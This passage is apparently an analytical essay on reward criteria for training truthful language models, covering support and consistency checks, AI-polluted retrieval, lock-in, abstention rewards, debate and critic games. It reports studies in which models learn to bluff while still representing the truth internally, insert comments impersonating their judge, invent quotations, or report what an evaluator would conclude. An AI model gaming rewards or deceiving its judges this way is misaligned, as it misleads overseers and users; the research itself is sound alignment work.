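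4. The verifier now finds "March" supported and "April" contradicted.

A support criterion would have given the claim no reward at step 1, so it makes such errors less likely to enter the corpus. Once an error is in the corpus, though, the criterion rewards the model for repeating it, and the true claim now gets a reward of 0 under either criterion.

At step 4, the verifier mistakenly counts copies as independent evidence. Suppose each independent page that states a claim triples the odds that the claim is true. Starting from even odds, three independent pages raise the probability to 96% (27 to 1). If two of the pages copied the third, the probability should be only 75% (3 to 1).

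Search can make the problem worse. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) found that when AI-written pages of the kind designed to rank well made up 67% of a document collection, more than 80% of the material that search returned was AI-written. Answer accuracy stayed stable, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the change. An earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (2024), also found that answers stayed about as accurate while retrieval got worse.

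The stable accuracy in these tests is reassuring about the AI-written pages, but it doesn't make them independent sources. If the model that wrote them was wrong about something, more pages by the same model would repeat the error. Yu and colleagues also planted deliberately harmful pages. A standard keyword search let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankings by language models suppressed more. Binary RAR's verifier also gets its passages from a keyword search.

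A good rule is to discount pages that merely repeat a model's claim and to accept a model's proof if Lean accepts it. This is better than keeping all AI-written text out of the corpus, perhaps by using only pages from before 2022. That filter would remove the refutation of ETH, which is AI-written, and keep pages that describe ETH as widely believed.

### How double counting can lock in a belief

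*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar loop mathematically. One language model and *N* − 1 users estimate the same unknown number. At each step, each of them makes a new, noisy measurement. The model also learns from the users' current beliefs, and the users learn from the model's. The users treat the model as an independent source, although part of its confidence comes from them.

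Let λ₁ be the model's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the model. A trust of 0.1 means counting the other's stated confidence at a tenth of its value. If each user starts with one unit of confidence, the model collects (*N* − 1)λ₁ units, and each user then gets back

(*N* − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a constant rate. The errors in the earliest measurements then dominate permanently. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. In simulations, the group approached the true value when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

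The theorem shows that the group won't end up exactly right, but not how far off it will be, so even an error in the third decimal place would count as lock-in. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking pulls in the other direction. Still, the formula shows why discounting recycled text helps. If both trust levels were 0.2, the product would be 4, and the developer would have to cut λ₁ below 0.05 to get it under 1.

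They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all run on a small OpenAI model, held opinions on questions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was the agents' beliefs. On all four questions, initially varied opinions converged near one end of the scale. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation shows how a group can become confident without learning anything. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

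Their data on real users are mixed. In a year of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version arrived. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, and other changes around the same dates could explain it.

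### Are models' claims becoming more alike?

If loops of this kind were already strong, models' claims should be getting less varied. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. They collected 70 million claims by 27 models on 155 topics, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic.

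But every model produced less varied claims than a web search. GPT-5, whose claims varied most, averaged 2,621 on this scale, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results. Giving models search results made their claims considerably more varied, though Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if model-written text comes to dominate the sources. They also found that, for topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. A verifier with an English corpus could therefore mistake the English-language view of an event for the consensus.

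Varied answers aren't necessarily accurate. A model that gave an official twelve different birth months would score higher on variety than one that always gave the right month. A truthfulness reward depends instead on errors being independent, so that one source can expose another's mistakes.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models degrade less than one when retrained on their own output. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained each group on its collective output for ten rounds. The single model was best at predicting real Wikipedia text at first, but got worse quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four did best on average. Diversity still helped when 10% of the text in each round was fresh human writing.

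These models were thousands of times smaller than current ones, and predicting text is different from stating facts. None of the experiments on feedback loops trained a model with a support or consistency reward. The experiments make it plausible that such a reward could entrench errors, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Allowing dissent with a caveat

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues worry that truthfulness standards could make society's beliefs rigid. An institution that judges AI statements might make a mistake, perhaps because a political group had captured it, and then repeat the mistake by following its own precedents. If it used AI judges that had passed its earlier tests, they might also repeat the mistake, even if no one cited the precedent. Evans and colleagues therefore want judgments to rest on outside evidence rather than precedent. They also suggest having several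 evaluating bodies, although this makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

Their main safeguard is to let an AI system state almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would see it as a warning sign if a system were forbidden to state an opinion no matter what caveats it added.

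A training reward can allow for this if the verifier keeps the caveat when it splits an answer into claims. VeriScore leaves out opinions, so it should skip "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" and count "Almost every scientist disagrees" as supported. If the extraction step shortened the first sentence to "The Earth is flat", the verifier would mark it as contradicted, and the caveat would no longer protect the answer.

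Evans and colleagues rely on users' annoyance to stop systems from attaching caveats to everything, but users aren't present during training. If a claim with a caveat always received a reward of 1, and a claim without one received 1 only when it passed, the model would maximize its reward by adding a caveat to every claim that had any chance of failing.

The developer would have to lower the reward for caveated claims to reflect users' annoyance. Suppose a caveated claim earns 0.8. Stating a claim flatly then earns more on average only if the claim has more than an 80% chance of passing. Caveats become informative, as Evans and colleagues hope, because a claim without one is likely to pass by the model's estimate. With a caveat, a dissenting claim would earn 0.8 instead of 0, but repeating the consensus would still earn 1, so training would give the model little reason to dissent.

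A caveat is weaker protection against skilled deception. A system could admit that most doctors disagree and still talk a patient into relying on the herbal tea. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring the system to state the consensus whenever it contradicts it. That gives the patient a reason to look further, but the system could still present only the evidence that favours the tea. Dissent with a caveat is therefore safer in a discussion among researchers, who can check the evidence, than in advice to someone who is ill.

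### Most dissent is wrong

The best defence of both criteria is that claims contradicting a good corpus are usually false. Suppose a corpus takes a definite position on 1,000 questions and is right about 980 of them. A model disputes half of the 20 errors, which is impressive, but also disputes 5% of the 980 truths. Only 10 of its 59 dissents, or 17%, are then right. Penalising every dissent would suppress 10 truths and 49 falsehoods. For most of its dissents to be right, the model could dispute no more than about 1% of the truths.

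Gasarch's record is only weak evidence that experts do much worse than this. Of the four conjectures he counts in his post, three turned out to be false and only the Unique Games Conjecture was true. But he wrote the post because three of his favourites had just been disproved, and all four were open problems. The established results still hold. The exponent 9/4 lies between the proven limits of 2 and 2.371, and the theorems about what follows if ETH is true remain valid.

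A careful verifier, then, would not have counted either discovery as a contradiction, so a consistency criterion would have let a model state both. But where the corpus reports a faulty measurement as fact, the same verifier would count a true correction as a contradiction. It could not distinguish that correction from the 49 mistaken dissents unless the model could supply a proof or a new measurement of its own.

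## Knowledge the verifier cannot check

Suppose an AI system understands a subject better than the people or models that check its claims, and it states something they can't verify. Evans and colleagues point out that if the evaluators penalise the claim, users lose the benefit of the system's better understanding, but if they assume it is correct, the system can lie freely. Training that requires support penalises such claims, while training that requires only consistency with the evidence accepts them.

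In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought this wasn't yet a problem, because a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected that to change. It has changed in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify many of the new results, but most subjects have no equivalent tool.

### The pull towards uncheckable claims

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, and let *s* and *d* be the coverage and detection rates for claims of that kind. If the verifier makes no outright mistakes, the average reward is *p* · *s* under the support criterion and 1 − (1 − *p*) · *d* under the consistency criterion. With invented rates, three claims compare like this:

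| Claim | *p* | *s* | *d* | Support | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, probably true | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Uncheckable, probably true | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncheckable, made up | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When *s* and *d* are both zero, *p* disappears from both formulas, so neither reward depends on whether the model knows the subject. The consistency criterion rewards a made-up claim that nobody can check more than a checkable claim that is 90% likely to be true. Under the support criterion, the model scores best by repeating what is already in its judge's records. If it had noticed a real pattern in medical scans that no journal had described, reporting the pattern would lower its score.

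The KL penalty limits the drift. Suppose that the reference model answers a prompt half the time with a checkable claim that is 90% likely to be true and half the time with an uncheckable invention, and that the verifier catches every checkable error. Perfect training under the consistency criterion would raise the share of inventions only from 50% to 53%. But if each checkable answer contains ten such claims and one contradiction fails the whole answer, only 35% of the checkable answers pass, and the share of inventions rises to 74%. Real training can go further, as it did when Binary RAR's model became vague at a low KL penalty.

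### Teaching a model to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this incentive by asking small models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which no test can confirm, because a function that passes its tests may still fail on an input that wasn't tried.

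The model earned *b* whenever it answered "correct", *r* for a counterexample that worked, and 0 for one that didn't. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that earns *b*. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, which is more than the bluff earns only if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1.

They also ran the experiment with logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". Honest answers never collapsed in runs above the threshold of 1, but they usually did in runs well below it. Just below the threshold, some models recovered because their honest attempts improved quickly enough during training.

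A plain consistency criterion sets both *b* and *r* to 1. The ratio then equals *p*, which stays below 1 however much the model improves, unless every attempt succeeds.

Rewarding checkable answers much more heavily caused the opposite problem. Before training, the two code models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. After 100 steps with the ratio at 2, the figures were 79% and 78%, but with the ratio at 3 they were 45% and 52%. A support criterion would go further and set *b* to 0, so the model would get no reward for recognising a correct program. Each of these results on code comes from a single run.

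Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles, which ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, still represented the truth internally. Before the reward training, they had fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. In the ten bluffing models, the probe still ranked a conclusion that followed above one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the truth they had stopped reporting. However, the probe's scores had shifted, and at its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the conclusions that didn't follow. A developer who didn't know the right answers would have trouble finding a new cutoff.

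### Hoping that truthfulness generalises

The simplest approach is to train a model on questions that evaluators can check and hope that it stays truthful on questions they can't. Evans and colleagues thought it very unclear whether this would work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that it isn't guaranteed to.

Suppose an engineer rewards a model for judging correctly whether code works. The model could learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, both policies earn full reward. They differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, reporting what the engineer would conclude earns more reward than reporting the truth. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a model is to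 learn the wrong policy when the feedback is perfect. That depends on which policy is easier for networks to learn.

Truthfulness seems to carry over between topics of similar difficulty. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports on training Mistral-7B, a small open model, only on biographies with the doubtful claims removed. After training, Wikipedia text supported 59.7% of the model's claims in plot summaries, up from 13.6%, and 53.6% in explanations of medical terms, up from 34.6%. Part of the improvement on medical terms probably came from writing less, since those answers shrank from 66 claims to 24.

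Results on harder questions are less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from easy labelled examples or from no labels at all. One method fitted a probe on simple size comparisons and applied it to mathematics and politics. When judging whether politicians' statements were true, nearly every method gave verdicts that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Most methods also lost more than 10 points of accuracy on mathematics when the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions. On political value judgments, which have no factual answer, they were about as confident as on mathematics. None of these methods trained a model with a reward, so the results are indirect evidence about truthfulness rewards.

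Other work on probes found similar limits. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on several kinds of factual truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them, but a developer can't collect examples of a kind of lie nobody has noticed.

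Some evidence also suggests that the training signal should match what the model believes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to admit its factual mistakes and tested whether this honesty carried over to other situations. One version used questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which it presumably believed. Training the model to call the right answer true made the wider honesty mostly disappear, but training it to call its own wrong answer true instead brought much of it back. So where the corpus and the model disagree, both support and consistency rewards may teach the model to say things it doesn't believe.

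### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate adds an opponent to reward training, like the opposing side in a trial. One model answers a question, another criticises the answer, and a judge who may know less than either decides whether to accept it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model as judge. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each answer. The generator's reward was the share of votes to accept, and the critic's was the share to reject. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

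Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them before training was a third complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the modest two-point gain because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

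The critic also tried to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the answers it was attacking. A word limit kept the main experiment stable, but such limits stop a critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend to subjects without checkable answers.

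*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well judges labelled answers to programming and logic problems, but did not train on the labels. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as it did without the critic, which means a higher detection rate *d* with little loss of coverage. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

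So the critic has to know more than the judge and point to something the judge can check. For code, that could be an input that makes the program fail. If a model makes up the exact birthday of a minor official, a critic may suspect the date is made up but may have nothing to show the judge.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work together to resolve their disagreement. The cooperative procedure gave the weakest judge an average advantage of 6.3%, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. That comparison used only one pair of models.

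*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a single model and limits its power to persuade. A user accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If five checks each let through at most 20% of the false claims that reach them, at most 0.032% pass all five. This is a support criterion with checks in place of the corpus, so it still rejects any claim that nobody can devise a check for.

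### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today will settle themselves. If a model states probabilities for future events, a developer can wait and score them. One common rule, a version of the Brier score, is

reward = 1 − (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the model believes that rain is 70% likely. It expects a reward of 0.79 if it states 70%, but only 0.75 if it exaggerates to 90%. The evaluators don't need to understand how the model made its forecast.

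Checking only *calibration* (whether events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time) would leave a loophole. Evans and colleagues describe a system that gives a 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but it can choose the false statement in order to deceive. The Brier rule penalises this by giving the system an average score of 0.91, when it would score 1 by giving the true statements 100% and the false one 0%.

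Evans and colleagues also suggest using prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, as a trusted source. Evaluators could revisit an earlier verdict when a market's price changes.

The delay is a serious obstacle in training because a reward for predicting that the lake will be dry by 2100 would come decades too late. A developer can instead reward predictions about events that happened after the model's training data ended, because their outcomes are already known, but then has to hope that good forecasting carries over to claims that are never settled. Many invented claims are about the past, and no future event is likely to settle whether a small plane crashed into the lake in 1962.

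### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Evaluators can also test a claim by asking follow-up questions. If a model has made up the plane crash, it may name different pilots in different conversations. Evans and colleagues propose a network that generates such questions automatically. They accept that a model may make mistakes, but they would require it to give its best guess on related questions and revise its first answer if those guesses conflict with it. This lets evaluators test whether a model lies to defend a mistake, even if they don't know the right answer.

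Consistency works less well as a reward. A common version, which Rahman and colleagues tested, rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. If it answers five times, the wrong answer wins the vote 68% of the time. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

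Developers can add a bonus for exploration, which keeps a model from settling on one answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change how they rank. If the model gives a wrong answer most of the time, such a bonus can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't make it the more common one.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how often this kind of training fails. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training with rewards for agreement or confidence eventually collapsed whatever the settings, although majority voting was among the slowest to get worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that initially confident models never collapsed, even in much longer training. But a confident model's initial majority answer can still be wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*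 (2026), which examines when majority votes can replace verification, says it is unsettled when such training works.

### Rewards from what the model already knows

Two projects from 2025 took the training signal partly from the model's own knowledge. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, small models wrote biographies, and a probe on their internal activity picked out the claims that they seemed to believe. The researchers deleted the other claims and trained the models on what was left. For comparison, they also trained on Wikipedia text and on biographies filtered in other ways. These are the results for Mistral-7B on new biographies:

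| Training data | Claims with support | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own biographies, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own biographies, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own biographies, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe's selection contained more errors than the selection based on Wikipedia, yet it produced the more accurate model. This is probably because training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, teaches a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. But keeping claims at random gave about half the improvement, because the answers became shorter. The number of supported claims per answer fell from roughly 19 to 8.

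Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this loss of detail. They had a base model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims, and checked these against Wikipedia. They used the supported claims as a checklist for that question, and trained a second model on both the supported and contradicted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. Reward training then gave the model credit for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the second model rated as true. Because scoring needed no web searches, it took about a fifth of the usual time.

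With Qwen2.5-14B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. Answers to another set of prompts also contained more supported facts. Rewarding only the second model's ratings raised the share in biographies to 69.6%, but answers to some prompts lost almost half of their supported facts.

Both projects still need a corpus, because the probe and the second model learned from claims that a verifier had checked against Wikipedia. Li and colleagues left claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle out of the second model's training, so it rates them by generalising from claims that Wikipedia does settle. The tests also counted only claims with support in documents, so they can't show how accurate those ratings are.

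### When every copy makes the same mistake

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce the base model's errors, though they expect the training on Wikipedia to correct some of them. Suppose that dozens of websites give the wrong birth month for an official, and a model has learned from them that she was born in March. It answers "March" every time, so a majority vote rewards that answer. Its answers to follow-up questions are consistent with March, and a probe for the model's beliefs classifies the claim as true. In debate training like that of Kenton and colleagues, the critic is the same model in a different role, so it has no basis for objecting.

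Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all learned the same errors from the same websites, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, but its unanimity makes it look much more reliable. Evans and colleagues suggest using judges built by different developers with different data. They expect many biases to cancel out, but not those that all the systems share.

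Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because developers use these methods when they have no answers to test them against. They recommend first testing the methods on questions with known answers that contain the same traps, such as a false popular belief. In the birthday example, only a source independent of the websites, such as the official's birth certificate, would reveal the mistake.

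## Rules that combine support and consistency

A developer can set *v*, the reward for a silent claim, between 0 and 1. A good value would depend on how likely silent claims are to be true and how much harm the false ones do.

### The cost of being wrong

Let *B* be the benefit of telling a user something true and *L* the loss from telling them something false, and let leaving the claim out be worth 0. If a silent claim is true with probability *P*, stating it is worth, on average,

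*P* · *B* − (1 − *P*) · *L*

This is positive when *P* · (*L* + *B*) is greater than *L*, so the developer should accept the claim when

P(true | silent) > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

In the earlier example, a silent claim was 32% likely to be true when coverage was good and 77% likely when it was poor. If a falsehood does as much harm as a truth does good, the threshold is 50%, so the developer should reject silent claims under good coverage and accept them under poor coverage. If a falsehood does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90% and the developer should reject them in both cases.

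With *B* = 1, the average worth of a silent claim is a natural choice for *v*:

| | 32% likely to be true | 77% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = *B* | −0.36 | 0.54 |
| *L* = 9*B* | −5.80 | −1.30 |

On this scale a supported claim earns 1 and a contradicted one earns −*L*, assuming that the verifier is right about both.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to tests of language models. It proposes that the instructions state a confidence target, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being right is above the target.

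A positive *v* also rewards inventions, which make silent claims less likely to be true than the developer assumed when setting *v*. In the example with poor coverage, 49 of the 64 silent claims are true. If the model adds 35 inventions, only 49 of 99 are true, and at equal stakes *v* should now be negative. The developer would have to keep investigating samples of silent claims throughout training.

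### Paying 1, 0 and −1

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of a model's reasoning against passages that come with the question. A sentence gets 1 if the passages entail it, 0 if they are neutral and −1 if they contradict it. Li and Ng add the average score to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

Neutral sentences can lower the score under this formula. Suppose an answer is correct and its reasoning has six supported sentences, three neutral ones and one contradicted one. The score is 1 + (6 − 1)/10, or 1.5. Without the neutral sentences, it would be 1 + (6 − 1)/7, or about 1.71.

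The training step makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely, regardless of the rest of the answer. A neutral sentence, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, becomes more likely if its answer scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. An invented detail that the evidence doesn't contradict is therefore reinforced as much as a supported one when it appears in an above-average answer. This may do little harm in reasoning, where many neutral sentences are remarks such as "Wait", but it would matter more in a biography.

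Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 36.7% to 54.0%, and accuracy at recognising false answers on another test, HaluEval, rose from 38.4% to 64.7%. The method also did better than rewarding correct final answers alone. But Li and Ng didn't try values other than 0 for neutral sentences, so the results don't show whether 0 is a good choice. When scoring draft answers, Xu and colleagues penalise neutral sentences as well as contradicted ones.

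### A separate value for "I don't know"

A silent claim may leave the user with a false belief, but abstaining won't. Yet some rules give both the same reward, including the reward of 1, 0 and −1 modelled on a default burden of proof. Under that rule, an invented detail with a 2% chance of matching something in the corpus and a 1% chance of contradicting it earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than "I don't know". If abstaining earns 0, silent claims need a negative *v* wherever they are more likely to do harm than good.

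Two projects have tested separate rewards for abstention. Both used questions with an answer key, so there were no silent verdicts, where the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer when *p* is above 50%. If abstaining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2.

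They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three values of *a* and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions with search results attached:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model was right 48.8% of the time and wrong 43.5% of the time. After training with a reward of −1 for both abstentions and errors, it was right 60.3% of the time but still wrong 39.5% of the time, because it almost stopped abstaining.

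Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, though they say that the weight on abstention should depend on the application. Their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (*L* = *B*). Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and correct answers by 6.1. That change is an improvement if *L* is more than about 1.7 times *B*. At *L* = 9*B*, 0.5 is the best of the three values, but a model that always abstained would do better than any of them.

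*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives refusals a larger reward. A correct answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and an error −1. An answer with probability *p* of being correct scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so the model should refuse unless *p* is above two thirds. The reward also includes a point for correct formatting and up to one more for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. So the reward applies a test of support to the reasoning and a separate rule to the answer.

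They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, but the model got about five questions right both before and after training. It had learned to refuse more often, which is useful, but not to answer better. Under this reward, a model that accurately judged its own knowledge would have refused almost every question, so the collapse into refusals that Amatya and colleagues saw is close to the best policy on questions this hard.

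When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for a refusal to −1, the model refused more at first but later learned to guess, and it ended up answering 78.7% of the questions wrong. A refusal then earned no more than an error, so a guess was worthwhile if it had any chance of being right.

### Confidence in each claim

A long answer can mix nearly certain claims with guesses, and a single abstention can't express the difference. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to list its claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. They check the claims with VeriScore and train the model to give high confidence to supported claims, about 0.5 to inconclusive ones and close to 0 to unsupported ones. The value of 0.5 is a rough guess. In the example above, it would be too high for claims on which the evidence is silent if coverage is good, and too low if coverage is poor.

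They then train the model to make better claims, with the reward

Σ (*z* − 0.6)

where *z* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct claim adds 0.4, an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, and a claim the model leaves out adds nothing. A claim is therefore worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of passing, which corresponds to *L* = 1.5*B*. Because the reward is a sum, this threshold is the same for every claim. Under the VeriScore reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, it rises as the rest of the answer gets better. There is no third value of *z* for silent claims, so they presumably count as incorrect, and this part of the training is then a support criterion with a charge for each claim.

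With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% under the VeriScore reward. The confidence scores improved less. On FactBench, a set of real user requests, the chance that a correct claim got a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 54% to 67%. On biographies it was 68%, slightly below the original model's 69%, which Liu and Wang estimated from its word probabilities.

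They trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because, when they combined the two in one reward, the model gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. Most of its claims were correct by then, so giving every claim high confidence was an easy way to score well.

### A critic that has to name the error

Another way to combine the criteria is to let claims stand until somebody questions them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train two models against each other. For biographies, the game works like this:

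1. The generator writes four or eight sentences about a person.
2. The critic picks the sentence most likely to contain an error and states the suspect claim in at most eight words.
3. A validator checks that the claim really appears in that sentence, so the critic can't win by inventing one.
4. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim fails, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it passes, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

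In RLAC, the critic has the burden of production, because a claim it doesn't pick needs no evidence. But the critic doesn't seem to have the burden of persuasion. The validator uses FActScore's checking step, which counts a claim as unsupported when Wikipedia doesn't mention it, so such a claim probably counts against the generator. If so, a claim in RLAC is like an assumption in Carneades, which is accepted until someone questions it and then needs support.

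Wu and colleagues compared this with a method that checks every claim, using Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies:

| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC improved accuracy only slightly more than checking everything did, but it needed less than a fifth as many checks. With fewer checks to run, a developer could do a more thorough search for each disputed claim. In a smaller test on articles about common medical conditions, the share of correct claims rose from 90.9% to 95.5%, which was again slightly better than the result from checking everything.

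The critic has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the smaller Qwen3-4B reached about the same accuracy but made only 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6, so it had partly learned to make fewer claims. Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones did more harm, lowering accuracy to slightly below that of the untrained model.

For example, training changed what the critic disputed in the generator's text about Amina Wadud, an Islamic scholar. Before training, the critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

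However, if silence counts against the generator, the critic can also win by picking true claims that Wikipedia leaves out. The generator would then learn to avoid such claims, as it would under an ordinary support criterion. A developer could prevent this by giving the critic its point only when Wikipedia contradicts a claim, and using a separate *v* for claims that Wikipedia doesn't address. That would protect more true claims, but it would also protect invented ones that the critic suspects but can't disprove.

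### Flat assertions and marked conjectures

The wording of a claim can also decide which criterion applies. A developer could require support for flat assertions and only consistency for claims that the model marks as conjectures. One version of the rule would be:

| | Supported | Silent | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Marked conjecture | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Claim left out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

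If a claim has no chance of being contradicted, the model does best to assert it flatly when its chance of support is above 60%, and to mark it as a conjecture otherwise. If the chance of contradiction is above one in six, a conjecture isn't worth making.

In the lake example, the model could assert that the lake shrank by a third and offer lead in the mud as a conjecture, which earns 0.2. A user can then tell which claims the evidence supports. Nobody seems to have trained a model with exactly this rule, but it has three foreseeable weaknesses.

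The lower reward for conjectures discourages needless hedging, as a lower reward for caveated claims does, but it doesn't stop the model from adding invented conjectures. "A small plane may have crashed into the lake in 1962" also earns 0.2, so thirty such conjectures earn as much as six supported facts.

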